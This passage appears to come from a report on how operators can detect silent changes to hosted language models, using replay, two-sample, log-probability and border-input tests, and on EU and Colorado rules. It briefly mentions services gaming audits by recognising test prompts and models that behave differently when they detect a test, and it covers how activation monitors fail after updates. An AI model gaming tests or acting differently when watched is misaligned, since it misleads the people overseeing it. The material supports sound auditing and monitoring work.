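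An operator would also have struggled to detect the misrouting. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers and all of those fail, accuracy falls from 90% to about 89.3%, and the clinic would need nearly 14,000 labelled cases to detect that drop. But the developer's average is a poor guide to what any one customer received. Errors were unevenly spread because follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server. Rates also differed by host, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

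The clearest case of 2026 is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes complaints about the assistant's quality to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Why Anthropic's checks did not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed only slightly lower quality on most tasks |
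| Fault that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once | 26 March to 10 April | It affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff |
| System-prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Weeks of testing found no decline; a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop |

Again users noticed the problems before the company's tests detected them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied widely with when people used the product and which features they relied on. According to the blog Gaugr, a senior director at the chip maker AMD complained publicly that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. The company took more than a week to find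 the code that caused the deleted reasoning. That code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test.

Anthropic says that its API was unaffected, so a firm that tested the model through the API would have missed the problems in the tool its programmers were using. A firm that measured its baseline on 30 March, when two of the changes were active, would have approved a degraded product and might have mistaken the April repairs for drift.

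LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain, and argues that developers need information during an incident. The criticism fits the other two changes better than the cut in effort, which Anthropic had announced inside the product. The company now promises broad tests for every change to the system prompt, gradual releases, and more staff using the same version as customers.

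These incidents come from the companies' own accounts, which outsiders can't check. They also leave out any company that had similar faults but published nothing.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how much developers disclose about changes to their models after release. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, and the link between safety evaluations and the model on offer. One rater answered them for nine developers, using public documents and ordinary API access. Some answers earn more than one point, and the maximum score is 37. Seven companies that host other developers' models were scored on a separate set of four questions.

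The developers' mean score was 16.4 points, or 44.4%. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Six of the seven hosts met three of their four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two.

| Practice | Developers, of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Publishes a changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
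| Has terms that leave outsiders free to benchmark | 3 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

The developers document launches much better than later changes. Only three or four of them (both numbers appear in the paper) describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and only two flag changes that affect safety.

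OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", so an auditor can't tell which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest to linking its results to the released product, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company evaluated the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. Even a matching name would not prove which weights, prompt or filters produced an answer, because the name in an API response is only the developer's own statement.

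Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each deployed model by a hash, a string computed from the model's contents, so any change to the model changes the hash. An operator who records the hash when approving a model can check it later to see whether the model has changed. The operator presumably still has to trust that Replicate runs the files the hash identifies.

Abraham and Bucknall note that a zero means they found no public disclosure and is not evidence of misconduct. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies again, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, which limited what the rater could check. The scorecard doesn't measure how often models change or how much harm the changes cause, so OpenAI's first place doesn't show that its models are the most stable.

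### Contracts that limit testing

Of the six developers whose terms the scorecard counts as restricting outside tests, only Cohere names benchmarking, barring use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have clauses against competing products, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Together AI, which hosts models, also prohibits benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its clause against competing products, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports.

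The count of six probably overstates the obstacle for an ordinary operator. A clinic that reruns old intake forms to check its own tool is not building a rival to Claude, so a developer would have little reason to object, though Cohere's wording is broad enough to worry a cautious lawyer. The clauses matter more for a shared testing service that compares several developers' models and publishes the results.

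Other contracts shift monitoring towards the operator. Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026), a consultancy's advice to technology companies, recommends contracts that describe drift as natural in AI systems and not as a breach of warranty. It also suggests making customers responsible for monitoring high-risk results. If a clinic buys a product built on another company's language model, its vendor could then make it responsible for detecting changes, while the model's developer reserves the right to restrict the clinic's tests.

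### Three triggers for disclosure

AI laws and codes, like the 2011 bank guidance, often don't define a "material" or "substantial" change. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these words with three triggers, each with its own duty.

A capability trigger requires the developer to repeat its full safety evaluation when a change moves benchmark scores past a set limit, significantly alters how often the model refuses a fixed set of requests, or adds a dangerous capability. A drift trigger requires the developer to update its documentation when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a calibrated limit. A component trigger requires the developer to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to a system prompt, filter, routing policy, computing budget or other part of the system around the model.

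Component triggers would have covered two of the three changes to Claude Code, the cut in reasoning effort and the limit on answer length. If the reporting period had been a day or two, customers who noticed worse code on 17 April could have linked it to the new prompt. The triggers would have helped much less in August 2025, because a developer can't disclose a routing error that it hasn't noticed. Ordinary traffic management might count as a change of routing policy. The proposal sets no minimum size for a component change, so a busy service could issue more notices than clinics would read.

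Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their numerical limits are only illustrations and that someone must still decide which behaviours matter. Developers could tune a model to give stable answers to the reference prompts while its other behaviour drifts. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The scheme suits hosted models best, because organisations that run models with freely downloadable weights may alter them. Abraham and Bucknall also expect developers to resist fixed limits, which would raise their costs and expose them to more audits.

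Abraham and Bucknall also propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in governance, auditing or academic research, because disclosure is of limited use if nobody may check it. The safe harbour could require testers to publish their methods, notify the developer and have no commercial purpose. A private clinic or bank testing a model for its own business might not qualify.

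## Tests that detect a change in a hosted model

A clinic that rents a language model can't inspect the developer's servers, and Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders confirm which version is running. But the clinic can send the model prompts on the day it approves it and again on any later day, then compare the replies. Researchers have built several tests on this comparison, which differ mainly in cost and in how small a change they detect.

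### Replaying stored prompts

The clinic can pick 300 old intake forms at random, store the approved version's decision on each, and send the same forms again every night. Suppose an update changes the decision on 1% of all forms, and the model otherwise always decides the same form the same way. The chance that the update affects none of the 300 is

$$(1-0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

The replay therefore has a 95% chance of catching the update on the first night. If it misses the update then, later replays will miss it too, because they use the same forms. A set of 300 forms would miss an update that affects one form in 1,000 about 74% of the time, and the clinic would need about 3,000 forms to reduce that to 5%.

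The clinic should compare the model's decisions rather than its exact wording. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent the same 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of two open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the replies should have been identical. The replies never matched exactly, probably because of small differences in the chips' arithmetic and the services' software. A check for identical text could therefore raise an alarm just because a request went to a different machine.

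Developers may tune their models to known prompts, which would make replay less reliable. Cai and colleagues describe a simpler method, in which a service recognises a well-known test question, answers it with the genuine model and uses a cheaper model for other requests. The clinic's own forms are safer because nobody has published them, but a service could still notice the same 300 arriving every night. To make this harder, the clinic can store the approved version's decisions on 1,200 forms and use a different 300 each quarter. It has to store the decisions before any update, because a form added later has no old decision to compare with.

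### Replies that vary by chance

Replay is much less likely to detect a change when the model's decisions vary by chance. If 2% of decisions differ from the stored ones even when the model hasn't changed, the clinic will see about six differences among 300 forms each night. To keep false alarms below 5%, it can raise an alarm only when it sees 11 or more. The update that affects 1% of forms adds about three differences, so the clinic would detect it less than 30% of the time.

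The remedy is to collect several replies to each prompt and ask whether the old and new replies could have come from the same model. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed one for language models. They gave each model 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and asked it to continue each snippet for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten replies per snippet, the test compares 250 replies from a trusted reference with 250 from the service. The statistic is

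$$\mathrm{MMD} = \bar k(P,P) + \bar k(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar k(P,Q)$$

Here *P* is the set of reference replies, *Q* is the set of replies from the service, and *k̄* is the average number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two replies from the service. If a reference reply and a service reply also agree at 12 on average, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they agree at only 10, it is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4.

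To judge whether 4 is unusual, the tester can pool the 500 replies, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the statistic, repeating this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value of 4 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

In simulations on five open models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against versions altered by quantisation (storage at lower numerical precision) or watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). It was much weaker against the mildest quantisation, to 16 bits. It had more than 50% power against a model fine-tuned on computer code, even though the test prompts were Wikipedia snippets, so an operator's prompts don't have to match the purpose of an update.

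In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints. Each endpoint was one company's version of a Llama model made by Meta, and the study covered nine companies and four models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the original models themselves for comparison. To allow for ordinary 16-bit precision, they failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model.

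The services have probably changed since then, so the count is weak evidence of how they behave now. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that Together AI did not see the results before publication. All of Azure's and Deepinfra's endpoints also passed.

The result can depend on the prompts. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia snippets but failed on programming tasks and general instructions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) ran the test on three services that sell access to other companies' models and found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini at one service differed from the official versions. It cautions that a pass does not prove that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the replies it sampled.

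A clinic that rents a closed model can't run the original weights, so it has to compare the model's current replies with replies it saved earlier. The test then shows whether the service has changed since approval, but not whether it was the right model to begin with.

### Tracking log probabilities

A single audit of this kind cost less than $1, but hourly checks for a year would cost far more. Each reply also shows only which token the model picked. Some services return log probabilities too, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its leading candidates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much cheaper test based on them.

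The operator sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token and the log probabilities of the top candidates. It repeats the request, typically ten times, because the figures fluctuate slightly. The service processes requests in batches, and other customers' requests affect the arithmetic. The operator then averages the log probability of each candidate token, does the same on a later day, and calculates

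$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where *ā* is a token's average on each day and *n* is the number of candidate tokens. If three candidates averaged −0.50, −1.20 and −2.80 at approval and now average −0.62, −1.02 and −2.80, then *S* is (0.12 + 0.18 + 0) / 3 = 0.10. The first candidate's probability has fallen from about 61% to 54%. Shuffling the two sets of replies, as in the previous test, shows whether 0.10 is more than normal fluctuation.

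The researchers tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. They scored it by AUROC, here the chance that a changed model produces a higher statistic than an unchanged one. The table shows their results, with a later method by the same group in the last row. The costs are for hourly checks over a year at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Test | What the service must return | AUROC | Yearly cost |
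|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Replies | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Replies | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Nearly undecided prompts | Replies | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Model Equality Testing does worse here than in its own paper, probably because many of these changes were tiny, some as small as a single step of fine-tuning. The advantage of log probabilities over the algebra questions is less certain than it looks because the confidence intervals (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944) overlap widely, but the difference in cost is clear.

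Another objection to frequent checks is that staff will ignore frequent alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 440 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule when they tracked 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 readings with the previous day's, and reported a change only if the test statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

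This produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year, which is few enough for staff to investigate. However, the rule leaves small changes unreported. A series of small changes could also go undetected because each day is compared only with the day before. A medical device can decline in the same way when its maker compares each update only with the last one.

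Nobody confirmed the 37 changes. The researchers wrote to four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with freely downloadable weights, whose users might expect more stability. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

The method works only if the service returns log probabilities. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, did so. In a survey from March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that Anthropic returned none. Companies can also make the test more expensive by requiring longer outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. Testing a single token can also miss a change that only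 shortens the rest of the reply.

### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

The same group later got similar sensitivity from replies alone. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use "border inputs", which are prompts for which two candidate tokens are tied or nearly tied as the most likely.

A model gives each candidate token a score *z*, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how strongly it favours the highest:

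$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens have equal scores and no other comes close, the model picks each half the time at any temperature. Suppose an update raises the first token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an operator would need a huge sample to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. If one token led by 2 points from the start, the model would pick it practically every time at the low temperature, before and after the update.

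Exact ties ought to be very rare, but limited numerical precision makes them common enough to find. The operator goes through four steps:

1. It sends hundreds or thousands of very short prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer.
2. It sends five of these prompts 50 times each and records how often each answer appears.
3. At every later check it sends each of the five prompts three times.
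4. It compares the shares of the answers with the recorded ones and averages the difference over the five prompts.

Using five prompts reduces false alarms. If a prompt is still evenly balanced between two replies, three requests will all return the same reply one time in four, making the tie look broken. The chance of this happening with all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

On variants of nine small open models, the method had an AUROC of 0.90, and 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.88 on the same variants, but it cost $67 a year, compared with $2.20 for the method. Some of these variants had subtler changes than those in the earlier study, so the last row of the table is not strictly comparable with the others.

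The researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry from Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B, on 29 January. Two others may have come from a similar redirect of a DeepSeek model, and the other five remain unexplained.

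A change counted as lasting only if it persisted for at least four days. This rule is another way to keep people from ignoring alarms, but it delays the warning and misses shorter changes. The limit on answer length that hurt Claude Code in April 2026 lasted only about four days.

Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. But the researchers excluded endpoints that charged more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the trial shows little about the large developers' most expensive models. The researchers could not test two endpoints on Amazon's Bedrock because the service hides the model's reasoning, which is the first part of its output. Border inputs for one model seldom work for another, so after a confirmed change the operator has to search for new ones, which cost less than a cent per endpoint in the trial.

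### Audits for a substituted model

Operators also buy models through other companies, which have a reason to substitute a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tested how well an outsider could detect this. Asking the model its name failed when the service wrote "You are LLaMA" into the system prompt. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy in earlier work, but they scored about 50%, no better than guessing, when the substitute was a quantised copy of the same model.

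Model Equality Testing did better on large models when the service replaced every reply, but lost its power when the service mixed the two models. When quantised copies supplied 20% of the replies, the test detected them about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. The statistic is a squared distance, so when a share π of the replies comes from the substitute, its expected value is π² times the value under full replacement. At a 20% share, that is 4% of the full value. For the routing error that sent 0.8% of Claude requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, it would have been less than one ten-thousandth.

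For complete replacement by a different model, a newer test is cheap and accurate. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have habits even when asked to choose at random, and these habits differ. The auditor sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored replies per prompt from a trusted source, using a chi-squared test, the standard test for differences between two sets of counts. Each prompt yields a *p*-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the models are the same. The auditor combines the five as follows:

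$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12 - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \tfrac12 - \tfrac1\pi\arctan T$$

One revealing prompt is enough to detect a change. If four prompts give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined value is about 0.005. A simple average would be 0.4, which would hide the evidence from the fifth prompt.

The researchers tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a closer look at four claimed models, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. With only 50 requests, it was right 91.5% of the time when the claimed model was GLM-5.3. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The method can also estimate which model replaced the advertised one, if the auditor has a stored profile of the replacement.

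A service could still recognise the test prompts, since few customers ask for a random colour 50 times. Miao and colleagues also found that changes to the system prompt or other settings could trigger the test even when the model stayed the same. This is useful to an operator watching for any change, but it means that a positive result alone does not prove fraud by the supplier.

An operator cannot settle whether a hosted model has changed without the supplier's cooperation. Cai and colleagues recommend that suppliers run models in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can prove which software and weights are running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced throughput by about 3% and increased the time to the first token by 16%. The operator also has to trust the chip maker.

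### Deciding whether a change does harm

An alarm from any of these tests shows that something changed, but the change may not matter to the clinic's patients. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between their statistic and accuracy on programming tasks (*R*² = 0.392, so one explains about 39% of the variation in the other). Some pairs of models wrote very different code but performed about equally badly. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge benchmark and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. One change that log-probability tracking found was probably just a new way of splitting text into tokens.

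As with the two-stage tests for hospital data, a sensible operator therefore runs a quick test often, and a more demanding one on its own task only when the first raises an alarm. For the clinic, the second test is the comparison on recent forms in which a doctor labels only the disagreements. If the changed model fails, the clinic shouldn't keep retesting it until it passes, for the same reason that device makers shouldn't.

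The clinic can also keep a regression set, a collection of cases that every version must get right, such as 50 forms that describe chest pain or that an earlier version misjudged. This will catch many faults that return, but a version that misjudges 2% of all such forms still has a 36% chance of getting all 50 right.

A regression set contains only stored forms, so it can't reveal drift in incoming ones. The clinic therefore needs to test fresh cases too. Some language models behave differently when they recognise a test, which is another reason to use ordinary recent work.

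The clinic also needs separate results for each group of patients. If one form in ten is in a language other than English, accuracy on those forms could fall from 88% to 70% while accuracy on the others rises from 90.2% to 92.2%, and overall accuracy would stay at 90%. The clinic could detect the fall with about 33 labelled forms from the affected group, but it would have to label about 330 forms picked at random to get that many.

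Even with good labels, someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose an accounting method that covers the whole system, including retries and human review. Their cost per request is

$$C = C_{\text{infer}} + C_{\text{retry}} + C_{\text{review}} + \sum_{k} p_k L_k$$

where *p* is the probability of a type of failure and *L* is the damage it causes. The sum includes only failures that an organisation can reasonably price. For severe harms, the organisation sets a limit that no saving can justify exceeding.

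The clinic's old and new models each made 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The new model missed 60 urgent patients instead of 20, but it sent 40 fewer people to same-day appointments they didn't need. If an unnecessary appointment costs $50, the new model saves $2,000 per 1,000 patients. But if the clinic has set a limit of 25 missed urgent patients per 1,000, it has to reject the new model whatever the saving. Abbas and colleagues offer a way to organise the decision, but the clinic still has to choose the limit.

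### Monitors that read a model's internal signals

A model update can also break the tools that monitor the model. Some organisations use activation monitors, small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals as it processes a prompt and flag content such as harmful requests or personal data. They cost less to run than a second model used as a guard. But each monitor is trained on the signals of one version, and operators often leave it unchanged when they update the model.

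Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained monitors on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and then tested the same monitors after 12 kinds of update. Duan used four monitoring tasks, read the signals at six depths in each network, and trained five copies of each monitor, which gave 2,520 usable comparisons. Duan counted a drop of at least 0.05 in AUROC as large.

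| Update | Comparisons | Large drop | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning through a small add-on (LoRA) | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| The same, merged into the model's weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning on a quantised model (QLoRA) | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The monitor for personal data had a large drop in 57% of comparisons, compared with 8% for the monitor that predicts refusals. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts, the personal-data monitor typically caught about 14 percentage points fewer of the prompts it should have flagged.

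The 2,520 comparisons provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would, because many of them share the same model, update and test data. Both models are also small by current standards, and one of the four tasks used artificial prompts. But the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning appeared in both models and persisted when Duan left out the artificial task or changed the cutoff for what counted as a large drop.

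Monitors that Duan retrained on the updated model recovered most of their accuracy, so the information was usually still there in a slightly different form. Realigning the signals takes less work and needs no new labels. In a smaller trial, this method repaired all 111 failures that needed repair.

Only the developer of a hosted model can retest monitors of this kind, because customers never see the model's internal signals. An organisation that runs an open model itself can retest its monitors, and it should do so whenever it fine-tunes the model.

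## The EU AI Act and Colorado: who must watch for changes

The law does not always require operators to test whether a model has changed. The European Union's AI Act and a new law in the US state of Colorado are general AI laws that deal with changes to systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The EU law requires operators to monitor such a system but does not generally require its developer to tell them about each update. Under Colorado's law, the developer must tell operators about important updates, but operators do not have to monitor the system.

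### How the EU divides the work

The AI Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are regulated products, such as medical devices, or their safety components. Others are used for purposes listed in an annex, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under Article 111, the Act generally covers a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that wants to stay outside the Act therefore has a reason to describe its updates as minor.

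Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the Act's word for the developer) must assess whether it meets requirements on accuracy, data, human oversight and other matters. The assessment includes testing the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. For hiring and most other purposes the Act lists as high-risk, the provider makes the assessment itself.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after such a change. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's scheme of authorised plans, but the FDA reviews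 each plan, whereas nobody outside the vendor has to approve the plan for a hiring tool.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) gives examples of how these rules apply. Moving a tool from supporting decisions to making them changes its intended purpose. An unplanned update that materially changes accuracy affects compliance, and even a new version of a software library may do so. The provider can hardly apply the rule without measuring the effect of a change, but the definition gives no method for measuring it.

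After a system is released, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies. Some of the data may come from deployers, the Act's word for operators.

Article 26 requires the deployer itself to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If the deployer has reason to think the system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial-services law.

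Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose to a high-risk one. An employer that asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may be doing the last of these. The original provider must normally give the deployer the necessary information, but not if it clearly ruled out high-risk use.

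| Provision | Who acts | Does it require a test? | Is the test independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment (Article 43) | Provider | Yes | Not for hiring tools; outside bodies assess many regulated products and some biometric systems |
| Substantial modification (Articles 3 and 43) | Provider | Yes, through a new assessment | As for the first assessment |
| Change fixed in advance (Article 43) | Provider | No new assessment; the provider's plan sets any tests | No |
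| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Analysis of performance data, with no set test | No |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Only if the instructions call for one | The deployer does the work, but the provider chooses the method |
| Deployer becomes provider (Article 25) | Deployer | Yes, as for any provider | Independent of the original developer, but not of the deployer |

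### An employer whose hiring tool is updated

Suppose a French retailer receives 400 job applications a month, and a vendor's tool recommends 30% of the applicants for interview. The vendor retrains the tool every quarter under a plan, documented before the first sale, that allows retraining as long as overall accuracy stays above 75%. The latest retraining raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, so the vendor treats the update as a change planned in advance and makes no new assessment.

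The retailer's instructions are to watch how many applicants the tool recommends each month. The normal number is 120, and a control chart with limits three standard deviations either side of that signals an alarm at 92 or fewer. After the update the tool recommends about 106 a month, so the chance of an alarm in any one month is about 6%. The retailer therefore has roughly an even chance of following its instructions for a year without getting an alarm.

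It would learn more by rerunning 1,000 stored applications, half from women and half from men, through the new version.

| | Recommended by the old version | Dropped by the new one | Added by the new one | Recommended by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (500) | 150 (30%) | 60 | 20 | 110 (22%) |
| Men (500) | 150 (30%) | 25 | 30 | 155 (31%) |

To judge whether the fall for women would hold among future applicants, the retailer can divide the net change by the square root of the number of changed decisions:

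$$z = \frac{60-20}{\sqrt{60+20}} = 4.5$$

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance in the stored sample. The fall does not prove that the new version is unfair, because the old one may have recommended some women who did not suit the job. The retailer can have recruiters read the 135 applications on which the versions disagree, with the names removed. At five minutes each, that takes about 11 hours.

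The Act doesn't require the retailer to do this or the vendor to allow it, and data-protection law limits how long an employer may keep rejected applications. But if the recruiters conclude that the new version is treating women unfairly, the retailer has reason to believe that the tool endangers a fundamental right, and must report the problem and suspend the tool. An employer that never runs the comparison may never have that reason, so the Act places more duties on careful employers than on careless ones.

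The retailer becomes the provider of the modified tool if it retrains the model in a way that the vendor's assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, for example by fine-tuning it on the records of people it hired in the past. The retailer must then carry out a new assessment and run its own post-market monitoring.

### Colorado's first law

Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists the act's other main duties as yearly impact assessments, risk management programmes and reports of discrimination to the state's attorney general.

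A deployer also had to review each system at least once a year, or hire somebody else to do so, to ensure that it was not causing discrimination. The law did not specify a statistic, but an employer could hardly have done the review without comparing results between groups, as the French retailer did. The law therefore came closer than the EU Act does to requiring operators to test their systems. The review covered only discrimination, so a tool that had become equally bad for everyone could have passed.

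Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes several years of negotiations between groups that wanted more consumer protection and groups that feared heavy costs for companies. The AI developer xAI sued in April 2026 to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case, according to the legal site Mondaq (2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the law weeks before its start date of 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

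| Matter | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's general duty | Reasonable care against discrimination | None in this law; other anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | None |
| Review for discrimination | Yearly | None |
| What developers tell deployers about testing | How they evaluated the system | Known limitations; no duty to report how they tested |
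| What developers tell deployers about monitoring | How to monitor the system | How to monitor the system |
| Updates | Developer revises its public statement within 90 days of a substantial modification | Developer notifies each deployer of material updates within a reasonable time |
| Small deployers | Exempt from most of these duties if they had fewer than 50 full-time employees and met other conditions | No exemption by size |

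### What the 2026 law leaves

Colorado's new law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers technology whose output materially influences a decision about a person's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or essential public services. Deployers have four main duties. They must tell people that they use such technology, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, let people correct their data and ask for a human review, and keep records for three years. None of these duties requires a deployer to test the technology or monitor its performance.

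Colorado's human review is thorough, but it can't replace a test of the tool, which Colorado does not require. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, must not default to the system's output and must have authority to override it. Under the rules proposed in August, the reviewer would also have to be someone who had not made the original decision. But a reviewer who reads one rejected application can only correct an error in that decision, and can't see that the tool now recommends 22% of women instead of 30%.

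Developers have more to do than deployers when a system changes. The law defines a material update as one that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to change the system's intended use or to materially affect its outputs or performance in a way relevant to that use. The definition covers changes to model parameters, associated software and default settings, so a vendor that only lowers the default score for an interview must send a notice if the effect is material. Routine maintenance and bug fixes count only if they materially influence the outputs or the intended use. The developer may give notice through public release notes if it tells each deployer directly about the release.

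The notice must come "within a reasonable time", which may be after the update. If the retailer were in Colorado and its vendor took two months to notify it, about 800 people would have applied under the new version before the retailer heard of it. The law also does not require the notice to include test results, so the notice may prompt an employer to test an update but need not show how well the update worked for the vendor.

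An employer that builds its own tool on a hosted language model may get no notice, because the developer has duties only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology to influence such decisions. The law also excludes natural-language technology that gives people information or generates content if nobody intends or promotes it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. As in the EU, the developer of a general model can avoid much of the responsibility by forbidding that use.

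The law would barely affect the clinic with the triage tool. It exempts medical devices under FDA oversight and most health-care providers covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA, though these providers still have a few duties, such as giving patients a general notice that they use such technology. The Department of Law's October cover letter says the law does not apply to state and local governments either, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

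### The rules of November 2026

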